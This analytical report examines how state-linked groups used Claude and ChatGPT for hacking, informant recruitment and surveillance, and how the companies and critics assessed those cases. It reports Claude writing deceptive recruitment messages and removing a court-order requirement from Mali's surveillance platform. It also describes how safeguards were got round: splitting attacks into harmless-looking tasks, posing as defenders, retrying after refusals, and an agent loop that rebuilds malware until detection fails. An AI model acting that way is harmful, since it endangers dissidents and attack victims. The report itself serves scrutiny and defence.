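*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) quotes Beaumont as saying that the hackers "aren't inventing something new". Anthropic largely agrees. Its report describes a heavy reliance on free tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The company says that only the way the operators combined existing tools and how little human labour they needed were new. Ars Technica compared AI with hacking toolkits such as Metasploit, which have automated parts of an attack for many years without making attacks much more severe. The comparison is limited because such toolkits help a hacker use a known attack, whereas Claude also decided what to try next and read what it had stolen.

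Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if only a handful of about thirty attacks succeeded, and whether people working in the usual way would have done better. Answering that requires knowing how often comparable human teams succeed against similar targets, which Anthropic didn't report. But a spy may accept a low success rate if attempts take few resources, since access to one government agency and one major technology company could justify the whole campaign.

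Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, also doubted the claims about autonomy. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", and complained that ordinary users had to put up with flattery, refusals and nonsense. Murray also thought the report implied that Claude had worked more reliably for the hackers than it usually does, although he noted that the errors Anthropic admitted might explain the low success rate.

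Tentler's objection was reasonable, but there were already signs that he was wrong about what other people could do. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework around a publicly available version of ChatGPT and used it to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, CyberScoop reported. *Sovereign by necessity* collects much stronger evidence from 2026. In March, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that over eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per full attempt, though no public model had finished it.

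By July the strongest closed models could finish a test of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The best models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Testers had switched off the safeguards and the network was weakly defended, so the result doesn't predict success against a well-protected ministry. The models were also newer than the one GTG-1002 used. But the result refutes the general claim that models can't carry out a long intrusion on their own.

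How autonomous the operation was remains in dispute, and Anthropic's own statements have varied. In its report, Anthropic described AI agents that worked "largely autonomously", but in its summary it described an attack "without substantial human intervention". Klein called it the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, told reporters that the balance was shifting towards automation while people still "anchored" key elements, The Star reported. The phase-by-phase account supports him, since Claude did most of the steps but didn't choose the targets or decide when to attack.

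Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have an interest in the subject, since it sells models to security companies, and Graham used the case to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. Meta had an interest too, because it published open-weight models. The three immediate steps that Graham urged in his opening statement were government testing of new models, more sharing of threat intelligence, and better AI tools for defenders, none of which was a restriction on open models.

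### The hearing in Congress

On 26 November 2025, three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to ask for witnesses (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). They wanted to hear from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Graham appeared for Anthropic on 17 December.

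Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the operation the first known AI-powered cyberattack on the United States, and Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who presided, called it a deliberate attempt to undermine America. Graham's written testimony described the targets more carefully, as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies", which could include American firms but doesn't identify any.

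Magaziner pressed Graham on why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice. Graham pointed to the hidden connections, the harmless appearance of each separate task and the attackers' lies to the model. Two weeks was a long time given Claude's speed, since in Anthropic's own examples a break-in or a search through a database took hours. The company told Congress that it had since improved its classifiers and was prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

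Magaziner asked whether the hackers had posed as people who wanted help protecting themselves from an attack. Graham said that was part of it, and called it "one of the key issues with cybersecurity". Magaziner thought a request for help in finding one's own weaknesses should be flagged immediately. But defenders make the same requests every day, and a filter strict enough to stop every spy would also block many defenders, as Hugging Face found the following year.

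The Democrats spent much of their time on President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Magaziner asked whether any witness would defend it, and none did. Michael Coates, a security investor who used to run security at Twitter, shared Magaziner's concern. He said American companies can build safeguards into their own models, but they lose that control once China has equally capable ones. Graham worried that Chinese labs with enough computing power could train models as good as American ones at hacking, which would make attacks harder to detect.

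Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, predicted at the hearing that more attacks of this kind would follow now that one had succeeded. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Building the framework had been the hardest part for GTG-1002, but free programs now reproduce much of it.

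## A Russian-linked operation and a group of Chinese students (2026)

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers espionage operations by two groups. GTG-20006 resembles Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-10007 included two undergraduates in Changsha, China. Both groups used Claude for much of the work, and neither needed Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The company found hackers only on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

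### What the Russian-linked group stole

Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear, spies mainly on governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT providers, and Microsoft (2026) says the group's objectives rarely change. GTG-20006's targets mostly fit that description. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The count includes organisations that GTG-20006 had only planned to attack or had examined from outside.

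The group was especially interested in drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its design, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. The list of suppliers would also have helped the group choose its next targets.

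The group also targeted individuals, including at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts, exported their conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, and hid the signs that someone else was reading them. This was a familiar Russian method by then. In March 2026 the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned that Russian-linked hackers had taken over thousands of messaging accounts, according to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026).

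GTG-20006 mostly used device code phishing to get into email accounts. Microsoft lets people sign in on a device that has no proper browser by typing a short code into a Microsoft page on another device. The attacker starts such a sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the code on the genuine Microsoft page, which gives the attacker access to the victim's account. The group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

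One large theft had no obvious connection with Ukraine. The group used stolen credentials to break into a government technology authority in North Africa and took over the server that managed the authority's accounts. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies. A spy service could use such records to identify people or to invent convincing false identities. Criminals also buy them, so this theft is weaker evidence of state involvement than the drone thefts are.

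### Hotel Wi-Fi

GTG-20006 reached some of its targets while they were travelling. It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their DNS settings, which determine the computer address that a website's name leads to. The group used this to send hotel guests to its own servers, where it had prepared fake prompts to get them to install malware on their computers or phones. It also stole guest records from hotel management systems and matched them with data from the guests' devices, so it could pick out people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

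Microsoft described the same campaign on 31 July, six weeks before Anthropic did, and named it CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft attributes it to Storm-2945, which it considers a branch of Midnight Blizzard. It bases this on similarities with another branch's phishing, the way the hackers copied email and approached people through messaging apps, and their choice of victims. Microsoft also saw Storm-2945 use AI in a large part of its operations.

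The two companies' accounts fit together well. In July Microsoft didn't yet know how the hackers had got into the hotel networks, but it suspected they had come in through shared services because many venues had similar equipment. Anthropic later reported that the hackers had used stolen administrator credentials to gain access to the Wi-Fi companies, which supports that suspicion. Anthropic's list of the group's malware also includes a program whose name matches a disguise Microsoft had described.

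But this confirmation is not fully independent, because Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and both accounts may rest on some of the same evidence. Anthropic does give its own reasons, saying that one operator spoke Russian and that the operator's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage.

A third company, the security firm ReliaQuest, had compared the hotel attacks to the work of a group from a different Russian service, military intelligence's APT28, or Forest Blizzard. *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* (Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues, 2026) did not attribute the campaign to APT28, because only the methods were similar and ReliaQuest had found no shared infrastructure or code. Microsoft also noticed the resemblance but still attributed the campaign to Storm-2945. *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi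 with CaptiveCrunch* (iTnews, 2026) noted that nobody has established a direct link between the two Russian groups' operations.

The companies also saw different victims. Capraro and colleagues found compromised Wi-Fi equipment in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The travellers using it worked in finance, law, health care, energy and retail, which suggested a campaign against business travellers in general. Both accounts could be right if the group collected data on everyone and then picked out the guests who interested it, as Anthropic describes. Nobody has published a total number of victims.

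Russian hackers were attacking hotel guests long before AI could help them. Fortune (2017) reported that the security company FireEye had linked such attacks to APT28 with moderate confidence that year, and that Moscow vehemently denied it. Hackers had already used similar methods to get into a US government employee's computer at a hotel in Europe in the autumn of 2016.

The evidence that GTG-20006 works for Russia is fairly strong, mainly because of what it stole and because Microsoft has followed Midnight Blizzard for years. The evidence linking it to the SVR in particular depends more on Microsoft's judgement. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that Russia's embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

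### The loop that rebuilt detected malware

Security products recognise much malware by its signature, a description of a known malicious program that they can match against files on a computer. Once a defender has written a signature, every customer's computer can block that program. The attackers then have to build something new, which takes time and skilled people. GTG-20006 handed this job to AI agents, which worked in a loop:

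1. Agents checked whether security products were detecting any of the group's tools.
2. If a product detected one, the agents changed the tool and rebuilt it.
3. They repeated this until nothing detected the tool.
4. They then put the new version on a disposable server, ready for use against victims.

People stepped in mainly to improve the standing instructions that the agents followed, and they still made each decision about whom to target.

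Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". Writing a signature used to favor defenders, because a few analysts could force a team of hackers to start again. If agents do the rebuilding, the hackers spend very little effort, and the analysts have to write another signature. Anthropic says that this lets attackers outpace defenders "at least in theory". It doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how often the new version got past security products in real attacks.

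Microsoft found some support for this on the victims' side. The hackers were rapidly revising their main Windows malware. Another of their programs, which stole passwords and login data, contained comments that named specific Microsoft detections and explained how the code avoided them. Microsoft suspected that the author had used AI to write this program because its style was consistent and its comments were thorough.

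The loop only defeats defences that recognise a particular program. ReliaQuest recommends two measures that rebuilding malware doesn't get around. The first is making employees' devices send all their traffic through the company's own network, which stops the hotel attack before any malware arrives. The second is switching off sign-in by device code, which few employees need. The loop is a greater threat to companies that rely mostly on antivirus software than to those that also control how their staff connect and sign in.

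### The students in Changsha

Anthropic calls GTG-10007 a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. The group shared tools and ran several projects at once.

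Its most ambitious project was the search for zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Agents took apart the software of network equipment, suggested where it might be weak, wrote code to exploit the weakness and tested it on copies in a lab. If the code failed, they revised and retested it. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the research continued while its owners were away.

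The group put the most effort into a major security product that organisations install to detect intruders. It found several previously unknown flaws in the product and confirmed them in its own lab. The dozen or more flaws in network equipment are less certain, because Anthropic calls them only "possible" and Claude had exaggerated its discoveries for GTG-1002 the year before.

GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations in fields including education, energy, health care and government. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education-technology company and gained enough access to a retailer's live systems to show that it could change them. It also took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

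Anthropic says the operators directed their hands-on hacking only at victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the theft in Southeast Asia. The most likely explanation is that automated workflows carried out that theft with little human involvement, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

### Was GTG-10007 working for the state?

Anthropic says the group's collection of documents matched state intelligence priorities. It doesn't directly accuse Beijing or say that any official ordered the work, and it gives no confidence level for a link to the government.

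There is some evidence of a state customer:

- The group's automated workflows looked for weak points in the networks of foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, including diplomatic agencies. It also tried to exploit flaws in network equipment belonging to several governments.
- Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule and collected military doctrine, regional defence news, US military contract notices and similar material.
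- Another program summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report and sent it to a distribution portal. Someone was presumably meant to read it there.

The evidence against is about as good:

- The doctrine and defence material was publicly accessible. A contractor, a research company or a student with an interest in military affairs could have wanted it too.
- A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to choose only Chinese organisations for hands-on hacking. The group's workflows also looked for weak points at more than a dozen Chinese companies.
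- At least one member was looking for a job in hacking, which suggests that he or she didn't already have a secure one with the state.
- Using an American model from China doesn't imply official backing. Claude is popular among Chinese engineers, who reach it through overseas proxies that their employers often pay for, according to Huang, in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

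One guess is that the group was building something to sell, which would account for both lists. Zero-days and intelligence digests both have buyers, and having some to show would help a student get a job in offensive hacking. Chinese organisations could have been practice targets, or other clients may have been paying for access to them. Anthropic has published nothing that shows or rules out a state contract. The evidence supports "state-aligned" at most, and that term fits the collection of documents better than the break-ins.

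### Does skill still point to a state?

Investigators have long treated sophisticated hacking as a sign of state involvement and crude hacking as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) explains. Anthropic says the main difference between criminal and state-sponsored groups is "no longer sophistication but intent".

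GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 partly support this. An investigator with only the technical facts might well have mistaken the students for the state service. The students targeted more organisations and ran a research programme that found previously unknown flaws, while the Russian-linked group got in mainly through deceptive sign-ins.

Capraro and colleagues noticed that the hotel attackers redirected all of the guests' traffic, whereas APT28 had selected what it wanted in its earlier campaign. They thought this might indicate "a less sophisticated or less careful actor than APT28". If Microsoft is right, the attackers were one of Russia's best-known espionage groups, so careless work does not rule out an established state group.

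Anthropic's evidence can't show how often the old rule now fails. The company chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and says they aren't typical. Martin (2026) writes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts largely applauded the report, but notes that it gives no overall figures for misuse. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether these students are an exception or one group among hundreds. If states still run most advanced operations, skill remains a useful clue to state involvement, though a weaker one than before.

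The students also had some expertise. They were studying a relevant subject, and at least one had worked in the security industry. Their case shows that AI lets a few trained people do the work of a much larger team, which is a smaller change than letting anyone do it. The lone hacktivist in Anthropic's report may be better evidence of that larger change, but Anthropic doesn't describe that person's training.

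Sophistication can also mean either the amount of skilled labour in an operation, such as the number of tools built, systems searched and victims handled at once, or the ability to do something defenders haven't seen before or stay hidden for years. AI has clearly made the first kind easier to achieve. Anthropic says that none of the operations it describes depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the attackers relied on familiar methods such as phishing, stolen credentials and unpatched equipment. The cases therefore don't show that amateurs can match states in the second kind. But finding zero-days used to take rare expertise, and the students' success at it is probably the best evidence that the gap between amateurs and states is closing.

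Other investigators broadly accept the point about labour. David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works on security at Google, compared AI to the commercial spyware industry, which also gave state-grade tools to people who could not have built them. Anthropic (2026), in its study of 832 banned accounts, also questioned whether technical sophistication is a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is.

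Losing skill as a clue may matter less than it first appears, because careful attributions didn't rest on it. Microsoft tied Storm-2945 to Midnight Blizzard through particular habits and victims. Anthropic's staff cited infrastructure, targets and working hours when they explained the GTG-1002 attribution, even though the company had called that operation highly sophisticated. Investigators have to infer intent from the same kinds of evidence. This worked fairly well for GTG-20006, since few customers besides Russia would want both the private conversations of former Ukrainian officials and the designs of a drone's vision system. It worked badly for GTG-10007, whose targets suggested two different aims.

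AI could also make hackers' habits less useful for identifying them. Investigators often recognise a group by its programmers' coding style, but groups that have Claude write their malware may produce similar code. On the other hand, an AI developer can sometimes learn things about its users that no victim could. A hacked company would have had little chance of discovering that one of the people responsible was an undergraduate preparing for a job interview. The developer loses much of that advantage when hackers use stolen API keys.

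## Surveillance of dissidents and recruitment of informants with chatbots

Intelligence officers do much of their work without hacking, by reading what people post, keeping files on them and persuading some of them to inform on others. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a series of such operations that the company stopped between January and July. Most of the users were in China or Iran, and most of their targets belonged to groups that those governments have long pursued, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement, Hong Kong democrats and opponents of Iran's rulers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) points out that these users, like the hackers, used only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

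### Recruiting informants in Syria

The most detailed account is of GTG-14010, the Chinese government-aligned operation against Uyghurs in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-western China. Some Uyghur fighters recently joined Syria's new army, and Beijing classes their units as terrorists. The operator worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and wanted to pay people with access to those units to report on them.

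Besides the WhatsApp messages, the operator had copied posts from dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned all of this into structured records in Chinese, worked out which accounts on different services belonged to the same person, and mapped who was connected to whom.

Claude then helped the operator choose whom to approach by looking for people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause, and scoring how approachable each one was. The operator also picked out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage.

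The approach lasted several days. Claude wrote the opening messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and advised the operator on what to say next. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect. This check was weak because Claude was reviewing its own work and the operator didn't know enough Arabic to notice a mistake.

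Finally, Claude formatted the results for someone further up the reporting chain. Anthropic suspects this was a case officer, who manages informants for an intelligence service. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone in Syria took the money or supplied information, so the operation may have produced nothing.

The operator also worked on finding Uyghur businesses in Syria and planned to discredit journalists in the Uyghur diaspora, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*, with bots and mass complaints to the platforms the journalists used. In addition, the operator drafted bids and brochures for selling surveillance platforms to Chinese government offices.

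The bids are the best public evidence that the operator was a contractor, because a state security office would more likely buy such platforms than sell them. The interest in relatives in Xinjiang suggests close contact with the security services, but either an officer or a well-connected contractor could have that. Low confidence seems about right on whether the operator was a contractor or an officer.

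Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. It did not decline to write the recruitment messages, which were also meant to deceive people and could have put them in serious danger.

OpenAI described a cruder attempt in its February 2026 report. People with a few accounts used ChatGPT to draft emails from Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, to US state-level officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails offered paid consulting work described as relaxing and confidential, flattered the recipients about their government experience, and urged a quick move to a video call. One user also asked for help installing live face-swapping software, and ChatGPT answered from the software's public instructions.

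Several democratic governments have warned that foreign services pose as consultancies to recruit officials. But an ordinary headhunter might have made some of these requests, and OpenAI described only a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment". It thought the users were probably in mainland China, since they wrote in the simplified characters used there and were mostly active during mainland office hours. It couldn't tell whether they had sent any of the emails, whereas in the Syrian case Anthropic saw Claude translating replies.

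### Police and security offices in China

GTG-14020 compiled files on religious figures across Asia, including senior Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, members of the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong followers, some of whom were private citizens. The files followed a template with fields for each person's dealings with China, scandals and "grab handles", a term from the Communist Party's United Front Work Department for points of leverage. The users also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

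Anthropic believes that these accounts served a government-aligned intelligence operation, but it gives no confidence level. The targets closely matched the priorities of the state bodies that manage religion, and the documents looked like internal paperwork for state security offices. One user claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state. The user may have lied, as GTG-1002's operators did, but had little to gain by inventing a state job.

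Anthropic links the three operations it calls GTG-14021 to city-level police and state security bodies. They shared the mission of "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent:

- A cyber police unit used Claude Code to collect online posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors.
- Someone at a police academy, whom Anthropic calls a student in one place and an academic in another, drew up a list of ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning and watching their movements.
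- A state security bureau produced the daily briefings on dissidents abroad and the manual on how to make them.

The bureau also asked for the meeting point, route and end point of an upcoming pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of upcoming Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Organisers often publish such details, but a security service that asks for them may be planning to photograph or confront the people who attend. Anthropic doesn't say whether the bureau sent anyone to these events.

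A similar group, GTG-14022, gave Claude from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day. Claude scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them as briefings for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran the operation.

OpenAI had seen users pursue the same goals a year earlier, mostly at the planning stage. In October 2025 it reported banning a user who wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan Western social networks for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were traveling. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had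 built either system.

OpenAI thought individual officials were using ChatGPT, not that whole institutions had adopted it. Anthropic makes a much stronger claim in its report, that states are fully integrating AI into their security bureaucracies. The bureau's manual does suggest that one office had made Claude part of its routine. But the Chinese cases cover only a handful of offices and contractors, so a claim about whole bureaucracies needs more evidence.

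One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, had the model polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The reports claimed 300 operators in the user's province alone, described similar teams elsewhere and listed more than 100 tactics. In one case, operators had reportedly posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. In another, they had forged documents from an American county court to get a social media account taken down, but did not follow through on the attempt.

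Officials who report to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many of the claims, though it found traces of some. The user described a campaign that spread a false report of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023. The figures for the campaigns' reach are also believable because they are so low. Of more than 50,000 posts that the user's unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

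Li Ying, better known as Teacher Li, is a target in both companies' reports. He publishes protest footage and censored news from China on X. The cyber police unit in Anthropic's report tracked his account, and the law enforcement user in OpenAI's February report described efforts to harass him. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients had asked ChatGPT for comments insulting him. This suggests that officials and contractors share priorities, though it doesn't show that one office directed them all.

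China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of Anthropic's report and that China opposes smears and the distortion of facts, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. The newspaper adds that Beijing has rejected earlier accusations of repressing its critics abroad. OpenAI's February findings met a similar response. The denial in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) begins, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned."

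### Iran's case files and Mali's phone network

Iranian operators used Claude mainly to build surveillance software. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units, which it calls GTG-34007 and links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security bodies. It found evidence that the units answered requests from senior officials and vetted candidates for official posts. This is better evidence of state direction than Anthropic published for any of the Chinese cases.

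One unit belonged to an organisation that had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, and that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, had Claude do its engineering. Its main product was a Firefox add-on disguised as a prayer-time tool, which one member used to harvest the identities of social media users.

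Both units fed data into a central system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab labelled "action". The units shared no staff or code, but each asked Claude to fix the same problems with the system. Iran's mission to the United Nations didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, The Straits Times reported.

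GTG-30005, another Iran-linked user, compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region with Claude's help. The handbooks drew on publicly accessible material, including the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, commercial satellite images and websites that revealed naval movements. The user also collected known flaws in ships' communications equipment, and designed parts of a domestic surveillance system for the Iranian state that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Anthropic passed its findings on the naval work to government authorities, but it gave no confidence level for the link to Iran and named no agency.

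S2T's profiling system for Iran and the Gulf was only at the pilot stage when Anthropic banned the user. It sorted social media users by location, political leaning and six demographic groups, and included more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the system's later stages against real people. S2T did not immediately respond to The Straits Times either.

The largest system in the report is Mali's Lakana 360, which covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. The consultant behind it, GTG-50027, was a single Claude subscriber, probably based in Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service, ANSE. Besides intercepting calls and messages, the platform can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer that a secret meeting has taken place.

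Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The consultant had Claude remove this requirement from the component that writes an intelligence file on any phone number, so the system produces a file without requiring ANSE's staff to show legal authority. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

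Claude wrote the platform's software but did not write the files. ANSE runs the finished platform on its own premises with other AI models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but did not shut down the platform.

### Translators, analysts and engineers

Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that these governments were "automating parts of the job". He thought AI made surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The automated parts differ from case to case, and so does the evidence that AI did them well.

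The Syrian operation is the clearest example of a chatbot replacing a translator. An intelligence service that wanted to talk to people there in their own dialect once had to find, vet and pay someone who spoke it. GTG-14010 held live conversations without such a person. But nobody outside the operation knows how convincing the messages were, and a native speaker might have noticed oddities that neither the operator nor Claude could detect.

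Anthropic reports that a Chinese religious-affairs unit shrank from many teams to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic doesn't say how it learned the unit's former size, and a user's boast would be poor evidence. OpenAI's law enforcement user said that hundreds of people used AI for monitoring, translation and writing, and kept their jobs. AI may replace staff in small offices that do repetitive paperwork and increase output in campaigns that need people to run fake accounts, but two cases are too few to tell.

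A chatbot's errors are harder to detect in surveillance than in hacking. When Claude gave GTG-1002 a password that didn't work, the operators found out as soon as they tried it. A security office has no such test for a false report about a private citizen's politics, and the citizen may be questioned because of the report. The office may not even care about the errors if its superiors count reports but never check them.

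The evidence is strongest that chatbots can replace engineers, because the software exists. One consultant in Mali did work alone that would normally take a team or a contract with a surveillance vendor, and the customer put the result into use. The Qom unit's browser add-on was also used. These people may not have been beginners, and Anthropic doesn't say how reliable Lakana 360 is. But software keeps working after its author loses access to Claude, whereas the Syrian operator could no longer use Claude to translate after losing the account.

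Surveillance that takes less labour could also reach more people, even if Klein is right that governments target the same communities as before. An office that needs an analyst for each file will start with cardinals and famous dissidents. If a file takes almost no labour, the office can also cover college teachers and people who might file a petition. GTG-14020 and GTG-14021 did have such people on their lists. Nobody has shown that these people would have escaped attention without AI, and Chinese police monitored petitioners long before chatbots.

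### Where refusals held and where they failed

Neither company publishes complete logs, so the record consists of the refusals and failures that they chose to describe.

| Case | What the model refused | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment in Syria (GTG-14010) | Covert interrogation, fake personas on a large scale | Profiled people, wrote the approach, translated replies |
| Chinese police and state security (GTG-14021) | One user's weekly "stability maintenance" report, at first | Gave guidance on "controlling" ten named citizens |
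| Iranian units (GTG-34007) | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Built much of the surveillance software |
| Law enforcement user (OpenAI, February 2026) | A plan to discredit a Japanese politician | Edited reports on covert operations |
| Company working for provincial governments (OpenAI, June 2026) | Personal attacks on Li Ying | Wrote political comments on other subjects |

Chatbots refused most reliably when the request itself revealed the harm, as with requests to interrogate someone covertly or smear a politician. Anthropic reports that Claude refused about nine out of ten overtly malicious requests from GTG-30006, an Iranian user who built malware and phishing pages to use against people inside Iran. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller tasks and later sessions.

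Software is harder to judge, because a web page that displays case files looks much the same whether the cases are insurance claims or dissidents. This excuses some of what Claude built for the Iranian units, but the Mali case is harder to excuse. A request to remove a legal check from a system that writes intelligence files on any phone number is recognisable as a problem, yet Anthropic reports no refusal in that case.

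The user at the police academy got the guidance on ten citizens by trying again after a refusal. Another GTG-14021 user encountered no refusals over many sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases, and says it is using the cases to develop new safeguards and train its models.

An operation may go ahead even when a model refuses to help. The politician in OpenAI's February case was Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against her, including complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and the model declined. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that followed much the same plan. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. It found memes and one of the report's hashtags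 on several sites, where almost nobody had viewed them.

The reports from that user also described tests of Chinese open-weight models on local machines. Klein told Axios that Anthropic has seen other users switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Refusals therefore make an intelligence service's work somewhat worse and less convenient, but seldom stop an operation entirely.

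ChatGPT sometimes gave a partial answer instead of refusing. One user asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out alerts. According to OpenAI, the model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas on how to collect it. When other users asked who funded an X account critical of Beijing and who had organised a petition in Mongolia, the model returned only public information, which didn't identify the organisers or the source of the funding.

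Limiting a chatbot to public information is an effective safeguard when the user wants a secret, but much less effective when the harm comes from compiling public facts, as with GTG-14020's files on clergy. The Iranian naval handbooks included a roster of US personnel whose names all came from the captions of public military photographs.

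## Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

The security offices used Claude for help with particular people and tasks. Anthropic has also accused Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train rival models. It accused three companies in February 2026 and seven, including the same three, in September.

### Legitimate and illicit distillation

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

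Even a few thousand answers can be useful for training. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Their paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for a report, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of computing power like distillation because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

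Anthropic calls distillation illicit when it is a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's capabilities without authorisation. Such campaigns typically depend on fraud. The Shanghai project doesn't fit this definition, because the researchers used a few thousand answers and published what they had done. It may still have broken OpenAI's terms, which restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing ones. Chinese labs that want to copy Claude also have to hide who they are, because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

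### From fake accounts to training data

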